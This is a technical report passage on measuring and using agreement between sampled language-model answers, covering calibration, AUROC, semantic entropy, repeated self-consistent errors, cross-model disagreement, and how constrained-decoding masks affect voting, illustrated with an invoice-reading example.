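A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right. To measure miscalibration, researchers sort the answers into bands by score and find the gap between average score and accuracy in each band. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

To choose invoices for the clerk, the company needs wrong answers to score lower than right ones. This is usually measured by AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers have agreement scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.4. Of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer scores higher in five, all except 0.6 against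 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

A model can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC. The invoice model from the start of the report reads 95 per cent of invoices correctly, and its samples for each invoice always agree. Its calibration error is only 0.05, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its right and wrong answers all have the same agreement score.

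### Agreement on hard questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate course had collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They drew 50 samples for each question, from GPQA and the AIME mathematics competition. Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the plurality answer was right, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if their rankings match perfectly. It was between 0.20 and 0.59 in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, so agreement was informative but weak. These are some of the results for GPQA:

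| Model | Average agreement | Vote right | Agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.80 | 52% | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, had the highest agreement but was no more accurate than the mini version. Nearly half of its high-agreement answers were wrong. However, only the third row comes from prompts that asked for a chain of thought, so the other rows are not tests of self-consistency as Wang and colleagues designed it.

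The students wrote their own prompts and did not record which versions of the models they used. Ding therefore repeated the main comparison on 48 questions, using known model versions. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than GPT-4.1 mini, 0.89 against 0.82, and both were right on 48 per cent of the questions.

Ding also drew ten samples per question from three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. Among answers with an agreement of at least 0.8, 20 per cent were wrong for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures come from few questions, but they suggest that a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

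Passing low-agreement questions to a larger model helps only if that model does better on them. In Ding's simulation on GPQA, passing these questions to GPT-4.1 gave an accuracy of at most 36 per cent, while using GPT-4.1 mini for every question gave 40 per cent.

In multiple-choice tests, some of the agreement comes from the order of the options. Ding tested two models on 48 GPQA questions, with the options in their original order and in two random orders. With random ordering, the accuracy of the plurality vote fell from 50 to 29 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46 to 39 per cent for GPT-4.1. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35 per cent of the questions. Both models chose D only about 15 per cent of the time, regardless of which answer was in that position.

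A developer can reduce this effect by shuffling the options for each sample, so that votes caused by a preference for one letter fall on different answers. Shuffling does not expose errors about the content. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that when a model gave the same wrong answer in every order, all the confidence measures in the study stayed high, between 0.65 and 0.89.

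### Comparing answers in free text

If the company asks what work the plumber did, ten correct replies may use ten different wordings, and a count of exact matches would show no agreement at all. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a measure that compares meanings:

1. The software samples several answers, ten in their main experiments.
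2. It puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A language model judges this.
3. It calculates the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ p(g) × log p(g), where p(g) is the share of answers in group g.

Suppose six of ten replies mean that the plumber replaced a tap, three that he repaired a boiler and one that he cleared a drain. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.90 with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all the replies meant the same and 2.30 if they all differed. A high value is a reason for the software to abstain.

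Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other, because a vague answer can follow from a precise one. This rule can also separate answers that a person would count together. A Llama 2 model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put the two replies in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

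For whole paragraphs, Farquhar and colleagues had a model break the text into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to those questions and measured the entropy for each claim.

Across 30 task-model combinations, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are now old. Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They state that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

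Later results are mixed. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports scores between 0.65 and 0.88 for small models. One 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.88 on trivia and 0.69 on medical questions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 ways of detecting false answers, using five samples per question for the methods that need several. On question answering, semantic entropy scored 0.59 to 0.66 across four models. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the tokens of a single answer were, scored 0.67 to 0.76 and needed no extra samples.

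Measuring the overlap in wording between samples is even simpler, and it did about as well as semantic entropy on trivia in *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026). But the two small models in that test answered only 5 and 12 of 200 questions correctly, too few to rank the methods.

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions. Semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, close to chance. Across the study, all the samples fell into one group for 39 to 99 per cent of false answers, depending on the question set, which made the entropy zero.

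The grouping method explains part of this. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped answers with similar embeddings instead of testing entailment. Two financial summaries that differ in a single figure can have nearly identical embeddings. On such summaries, grouping gave an AUROC of 0.49. A measure that used the exact degree of similarity between the same samples gave 0.75, so the samples did differ, but the groups were too coarse to show it.

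### Letting a model choose the most consistent response

Semantic entropy scores an answer but does not choose one. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) extends the vote to free text. The method puts all the sampled responses into one prompt and has the model select the most consistent one. If the answer is a list of names, for example, the sampled lists might all differ, but the model can pick the one whose names recur most often in the others.

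With eight samples from Google's PaLM 2, this method solved 90.2 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 90.4 for an ordinary vote and 85.7 for greedy decoding. On TruthfulQA, where the questions are open-ended and an ordinary vote is impossible, it raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1 per cent with greedy decoding to 67.7.

Accuracy on GSM8K fell with 16 samples. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model struggles with long prompts and counts imperfectly. Oh and Lee (2025) also report in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* that the method loses accuracy on short-answer questions. In a programming example from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), the model picked a winner without comparing the candidates. The method also returns no measure of agreement, so a developer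 who wants the software to abstain needs a separate score.

### Errors that the model repeats every time

All these measures assume that wrong answers vary. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the ones that don't. They sampled 15 answers per question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer and that answer was wrong. They then tested how well several methods separated right answers from self-consistent errors, and from errors that varied. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

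| Method | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A probe is a small network that learns from labelled answers to predict correctness from the numbers inside the language model.

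The fall to 0.46 follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. If all the samples mean the same thing, semantic entropy is zero, its lowest possible value. A right answer can tie with such an error but cannot have lower entropy, so the AUROC can hardly exceed 0.5. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two sets of questions. The other rows are more informative because those methods do not measure agreement and still did worse on self-consistent errors.

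Larger models do not seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As size increased, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed stable or rose slightly. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that checking for agreement cannot detect. Reasoning may add to this, since Althoubi found that it makes a model's wrong answers rarer but more likely to match each other.

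Different prompts often lead to the same mistake. On 28 per cent of the GPQA questions that students gave to GPT-4.1, every student who ran the question got a wrong answer with agreement of at least 0.8, even though they wrote their prompts separately. Ding warns that a minority of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

### Does a second model make the same mistakes?

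A second model can expose a repeated error if it gives a different answer. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore fed the first model's answer to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's internal states. The results are in the last row of the table.

The second model's ability mattered as well as its independence. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the original probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the score to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion instead raised it to 0.879. The larger Llama model's probe scored 0.874 by itself, so the first model's internal states contributed very little.

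Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found far more overlap between models' errors. They compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. For 349 models on questions with up to ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Accurate models shared more errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies.

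The figures of 9.6 and 60 per cent measure different things. Tan and colleagues counted every question the first model consistently got wrong, including those the second model answered correctly. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and these were multiple-choice questions, which have few wrong answers to choose from.

Two models can often make the same mistakes, yet comparing them can still expose most of one model's repeated errors. In an invented example, one model gives the same wrong total every time on 10 per cent of invoices. A second model reads 60 per cent of those invoices correctly and gives the first model's wrong total on 60 per cent of the rest. The two models therefore share an error on 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.60, or 2.4 per cent, of all invoices. Sending disagreements to a clerk would expose about three-quarters of the first model's repeated errors,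 but the clerk would also have to check every invoice that only the second model misread.

Ding also found shared errors between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about five expected by chance. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions, and attributes some of the models' agreement to flawed questions.

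In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) combined agreement between one model's samples with disagreement between models, testing free-text answers from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. When one model's samples agreed closely, disagreement with the other models was higher if the answer was wrong. Adding this disagreement to the usual score improved decisions about when to abstain. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a similar signal for deciding when to pass a question to a stronger model.

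Agreement between strong models does not guarantee that an answer is right. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, took votes among groups of three models on 200 radiology questions. One group was Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1, with passages from a medical reference site in the prompt. Its vote was wrong on 13 per cent of the questions. All three models chose the same wrong option on 9 per cent of the questions, so more than two-thirds of the group's errors were unanimous.

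### Adding evidence from outside the model

The main part of the radiology study tested 34 models with different kinds of evidence in the prompt. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them. Wind and colleagues counted an answer as dangerously overconfident if it was wrong, carried such a risk and had a consistency score of at least 0.80. The score is 1 when every sample picks the same option and falls as the samples spread out. The table gives percentages of all answers, averaged over the models:

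| Evidence in the prompt | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Short explanation by a radiologist | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Same, plus a distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| As many passages as would fit | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |

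The radiologist's explanation made the largest difference, but its author knew the right answer, so it shows the most that evidence could help. Ordinary search helped much less. The multi-step search raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but dangerous overconfidence was as common as it had been without any evidence.

Good evidence prevented errors but did not make the remaining ones easier to detect. With no evidence, two-thirds of the high-risk errors had a consistency score of at least 0.80. With the radiologist's explanation, the share was still about 60 per cent. Drawing more samples also helped little. For eight of the models, Wind and colleagues took a vote among 20 samples, or fewer for two DeepSeek models. Without evidence, this raised accuracy from 79.3 to 80.0 per cent and lowered high-risk errors from 9.4 to 9.1 per cent.

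The exact rates depend on who judges the risk. A second, less experienced radiologist agreed with the first on only 60 per cent of the high-risk labels. The questions were also text-only, although radiologists work mainly with images.

Evidence can also be used to check an answer after the model has given it. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a program that compared answers with reliable reference text scored an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 on questions about scientists. This method needs a correct reference that covers the question, and a search may not find one.

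For the plumber's invoice, the company's bank records provide such a reference. If the model overlooks the deposit in all ten samples, agreement is 1.0, and a second model may overlook it too, but the bank records still show the payment of 200.00. Where no record exists, a clerk can check a random selection of the invoices with full agreement, which would otherwise pass the threshold unchecked. If the clerk checks 300 and finds no mistakes, the company can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of such invoices are wrong.

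## What happens when the two methods are used together?

A company that wants both a fixed format and a vote can run its invoice prompt ten times under a mask and count the results. The mask makes the votes easier to count, but it can also change which answer wins. There is little evidence on the combination, and even less for records with many fields. The most direct comparison, by Reddy and colleagues, covers only mathematics problems with one short answer.

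### Votes that a program can count

*Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) notes that self-consistency needs answers that software can easily extract and put in a common form. A schema meets much of this need. At the rates Nguyen and colleagues measured for Llama 3 8B's JSON replies on GSM8K, about six of ten samples could be counted in a vote without constrained decoding, and all ten with it.

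Losing four votes does little harm if the unreadable replies are right as often as the others, but more if one answer tends to come with a broken format. For example, samples that account for the plumber's deposit might add a sentence to explain it, and the software would then discard the votes for the right total.

A field's type can also merge votes. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, restricting the answer to an integer turned 28.00 into 28, which matched the answer key. The accounting program needs pence, so its schema should allow any number, and the software should compare values after parsing.

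A mask can also turn an abstention into a vote. Suppose the company sends the model the plumber's note that has no total, and six of ten samples would have reported that the total is missing. If the schema requires a number, all six may write 0, and the vote would then return 0 with an agreement of 0.6. If the schema allows null, the vote can return null instead.

### Voting on a whole record or on each field

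Two records can hold the same data but differ as text. The company has to decide whether the order of the invoice lines matters, whether a missing field equals null, and how closely two descriptions must match. It also has to leave some fields out of the comparison, such as the model's reasoning, which would make nearly every record unique.

In *Structured Self-Consistency*, Xu, Huang and Zhang (2026) discard samples that break the schema, convert the rest to a common form, and return a sample from the largest group of matching ones. They tested this on planning chores in a simulated home, using five samples from each of two 7-billion-parameter models. Compared with greedy decoding, voting raised the share of action plans that reached their goal from 14.4 to 32.6 per cent for OpenPangu and from 32.5 to 35.7 per cent for Qwen2.5.

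OpenPangu's single outputs often broke the schema, so much of its gain may come from discarding invalid plans. A mask could have prevented many of those invalid plans with only one sample.

Xu and colleagues also report a large loss when Qwen translated instructions into goals. The share of its stated goals that were right fell from 49.2 to 17.9 per cent. The starting figure is doubtful, though, because their own breakdown gives at most 26.7 per cent for any type of goal before voting, and the overall share cannot exceed the highest share for any type.

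Voting on whole records becomes harder as the number of fields grows. Suppose a model reads each field correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. A record with 20 fields is then entirely correct in 36 per cent of samples, and one with 100 fields in only 0.6 per cent. If the model samples the longer record nine times, all nine samples will usually contain an error.

Voting on each field separately avoids this problem. Under the same assumptions, a majority of nine samples gets all 100 fields right 99.7 per cent of the time. Real errors tend to repeat, so the actual benefit would be smaller. Voting by field can also combine values that do not belong together, as these three samples of the plumber's invoice show:

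| | Labour | Parts | Tax | Deposit | Total due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 500 | 300 | 160 | 200 | 760 |
| Sample B | 500 | 300 | 160 | 0 | 960 |
| Sample C | 500 | 500 | 160 | 200 | 960 |
| Vote on each field | 500 | 300 | 160 | 200 | 960 |

Sample A is right. Sample B misses the deposit, and sample C copies the labour charge into the parts field. In each record, the total is still consistent with the other values. No two records match, so a vote on whole records ends in a three-way tie. A vote on each field gets the first four values right but sets the total to 960, because samples B and C both reached that figure through different mistakes. The resulting record matches none of the samples, and its total is 200 too high for its other values.

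The company can fix this by voting on the first four fields and having its own program calculate the total, which gives 760. Where no formula connects the fields, it can group related ones, such as an item's description, quantity and price, and vote on each group as a whole. The software also has to match items across samples before comparing them, because samples may list them in a different order.

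Another option is to return the sampled record whose values have the most support. This guarantees that the model generated the whole record. In the example, however, all three records tie at 11 when the votes for their values are added up, so the company would need another sample or a clerk to decide.

The clerk can at least use field-level votes to decide which fields to check. *MADP* (2026) describes a document-processing system in which several models can read the same document. The system gives a higher confidence score to values on which the models agree and flags disagreements for a person to review. With the three invoice samples, the clerk would check the parts, deposit and total, but not the labour or tax.

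### Voting on what queries and programs return

Suppose the company asks how much its customers owe. One sampled database query selects invoices with `WHERE paid = 0` and another with `WHERE NOT paid`. Both return the same sum, but they would count as votes for different answers because their text differs. *Query and Conquer* (2025) therefore groups queries by their results, and reports that this lets small models match much larger ones.

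*ReToolSQL* (2026) gives a clear procedure:

1. Sample 16 attempts at a temperature of 1.2 and take the final query from each.
2. Check that the queries are safe, run them, and discard any that fail or return nothing.
3. Group the queries that return the same results.
4. Return a query from the largest group, breaking ties in favour of the earliest sample and then the shorter query.

Discarding queries that return nothing removes many faulty ones, but it also removes correct queries when the right result is empty. For example, if no invoice is overdue, a correct query for overdue invoices returns nothing.

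The gains from voting on queries can be small. *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026) cites PET-SQL, an earlier system for which self-consistency added only about 0.8 per cent on Spider, a standard set of database questions. A vote among different models added as much as 6.9 per cent and reached 87.6 per cent accuracy.

*DeepEye-SQL* (2025) compares a plain vote with a method that re-examines queries when agreement is low. With Gemma 3 27B, the plain vote scored 88.3 per cent on Spider and 70.1 per cent on BIRD, another set of database questions. Re-examination raised these scores to 88.9 and 71.1 per cent. On BIRD, the correlation between a query's share of the vote and accuracy was 0.954. This correlation is so high that it was probably calculated from averages over groups of questions, but it suggests that low agreement is a useful warning of errors.

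Two queries can return identical results without meaning the same thing. If every customer has exactly one invoice, a query that counts customers returns the same number as one that counts invoices. Running both on several databases can reveal the difference. The same approach works for programs. The software can run them on a set of test inputs and compare their outputs with one another, so it does not need to know the correct outputs.

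Exact comparison can also be too strict. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) notes that two results may differ only in column order, or that there may be no two queries that return exactly the same rows. Its method scores each result by how often its cells appear in the other results, then returns the query whose result has the highest average. A partly correct result gets some credit, and the winner is always a query that the model wrote.

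### How a mask can change the winner

The earlier five-bit example, with a different model, shows how masking bias affects a vote. The grammar still allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. The model is equally likely to start with 0 or 1. After a 0, it chooses each remaining bit at random. After a 1, it writes 1111 with probability 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.6 equally among the other 15 endings.

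Without a mask, 00000 has a probability of 0.5 × 1/16, or about 0.03, and 11111 has 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. All valid strings together have a probability of 0.53. Dividing by that total gives the conditional target:

| String | No mask | Mask | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 11111 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| each of the 15 others starting with 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| all invalid strings together | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

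The model gives 11111 a higher probability than any other valid string, but the mask turns every string that starts with 0 into 00000. A vote among masked samples therefore converges on 00000. A single masked sample is 11111 one time in five, but by the bound given earlier, the chance that 11111 even ties with 00000 among 100 masked samples is at most 0.1 per cent. With 40 samples from the target, 11111 would win the vote at least 99 per cent of the time.

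The agreement figure is also misleading. It approaches 0.50 for the string that wins under masking, compared with 0.38 for the string that wins under the target distribution. The wrong string looks better supported because the mask blocked the alternatives.

Importance weights correct the vote when the software adds up the weights of the samples for each answer instead of counting the samples. Suppose ten masked samples contain 00000 five times, 11111 twice and three other strings once each. As before, each 00000 has a weight of 1/16 and every other sample has a weight of 1. The total is then 0.31 for 00000 and 2 for 11111, so 11111 wins. If several texts count as the same answer, the software adds their weights together.

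Loula and colleagues grouped outputs in this way and measured the correlation between a group's total weight and its score. With only a mask and weights, the correlation was 0.81 for database queries but between 0.14 and 0.22 for their other three tasks. Their accuracy figures average over all the weighted outputs, so they do not measure how often the winner of a weighted vote would be right.

Rejection sampling, including Xu and colleagues' method, also corrects the vote, but with a strict schema it may discard almost every sample. None of these studies measures how often a mask changes the winning answer on real schemas.

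### Reasoning freely before the mask applies

The mask has less influence if the model finishes its reasoning before the mask applies. Reddy and colleagues compared a vote among fully masked replies, including the reasoning steps, with a vote among free drafts. In the draft method, the model rewrote only the winning draft under a mask. The table gives average accuracy for six models:

| Method | GSM8K, 1 sample / 13 | MATH-500, 1 sample / 13 |
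|---|---|---|
| Vote among masked replies | 64% / 73% | 29% / 37% |
| Vote among drafts, then one rewrite | 78% / 83% | 42% / 47% |

A single draft with a rewrite was more accurate than a vote among 13 masked replies on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and it needed two model calls instead of 13. The scoring problems described earlier may explain some of the gap on MATH-500, but GSM8K shows the same pattern.

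In Reddy and colleagues' averages, voting added 8 or 9 points for masked replies and 5 for drafts, so the gap on GSM8K narrowed from 14 points to 10. These averages suggest that masked replies benefit more from extra samples, although the paper concludes that drafts do. Masked replies had more errors to correct, and voting removed roughly a quarter of the GSM8K errors with either method. The masked accuracy of the weakest model, a Llama with 1 billion parameters, stayed below 15 per cent on GSM8K however many samples it drew.

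They also tried using the allowed mass during the rewrite to choose one of five drafts. With this method, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 47.0 per cent on MATH-500 and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 35.2 per cent, almost the same as with a single draft. A majority vote gave 50.0 and 39.4 per cent. The allowed mass can correct a vote for the effect of the mask, but it is a poor way to pick one answer because it mainly reflects how easily a draft fits the format.

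If only the winning response is rewritten, the software must extract answers from free text before it can count them, and the rewrite may change a correct answer. The company can avoid both problems by letting the model reason freely in every sample, constraining each final answer and then voting. The trigger-token method can produce each sample in one call. Nguyen and colleagues tested that method without voting, so the size of any gain is unknown.

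### Do constrained samples vary less?

Voting needs samples that can differ, but masked samples can be repetitive. In Luan and colleagues' test with 1,000 email addresses, the samples visited 18.6 per cent of the checker's states at a temperature of 1.0 and only 23.3 per cent at 1.5. For web colour codes, the share rose from 17.0 to 31.6 per cent. The test had no unmasked samples for comparison, so the repetition may come from the model rather than the mask.

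*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) measured the effect of asking for JSON without enforcing it. Each model answered 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree", four times in plain text and four times in JSON. For "Pick a word", the most common answer across all the models was "serendipity", which made up 41 per cent of plain-text replies and 64 per cent of JSON replies. The number of different words fell from 52 in plain text to 36 in JSON.

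That result concerns agreement between models. Within one model, the variety of answers hardly changed. Four samples contained an average of about 1.7 different answers in plain text and 1.6 in JSON. Some models lost more variety, such as DeepSeek-v3.2, which went from 2.2 to 1.7. Enforcing the schema had almost no further effect on how predictable the answers were. For a typical model, JSON seems to leave enough variety for self-consistency. JSON may be more of a problem for votes among different models, because their answers become more alike.

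JSON can also change the answer a model usually gives. Parikh identified 144 cases in which a model repeatedly gave an unusual answer in plain text, and JSON significantly changed the distribution of answers in 53 per cent of them. Claude Fable 5 never chose "cerulean" as its colour in plain text but always did in JSON. A vote could therefore have a different winner in JSON than in plain text, even if the samples were equally varied. But these prompts have no wrong answers, so the study does not show whether JSON makes a model repeat the same errors.

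The prompt's format may also affect how much the outputs vary. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that full chat templates, which put standard markers around a user's message, produce less varied outputs than minimal prompts. That comparison did not involve the token masks used in constrained decoding.

### Measuring consistency between records

The share of samples that match exactly can be too strict a measure for long records, because two invoices count as completely different if one description is worded differently. In *STED and Consistency Scoring*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a similarity score from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit. They treat each JSON record as a tree, pair the most similar parts regardless of order, and compare numbers exactly and text by meaning.

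The score is not very sensitive to wrong content. In tests with deliberately altered records, paraphrased values scored 0.981 on average, while values with a changed meaning still scored 0.954. So one wrong total in a long invoice might barely lower the score.

Wang, Yu and colleagues measure consistency across many runs by the standard deviation of the similarity scores, with a smaller deviation giving a higher consistency score. By this formula, ten records that all differ from one another to the same degree would get a perfect score. They also define an average pairwise similarity, which does not have this flaw. They ran 75 tasks ten times at each temperature on six models, all now old, and consistency fell for every model as the temperature rose.

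*CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) uses a simpler score for function calls, based on how far the most common output leads the second most common. The score is above zero if ten samples split seven, two and one, but zero if they split four, four and two, even though agreement is still 0.4.

A company may also want different rules for different fields. *Object Aligner* (2026) notes that STED has no settings for individual fields, while another tool, Stickler, lets a developer choose a comparison method and weight for each one. With Stickler, the company could require an exact match for the total on the plumber's invoice and accept different wordings for the description of the work.
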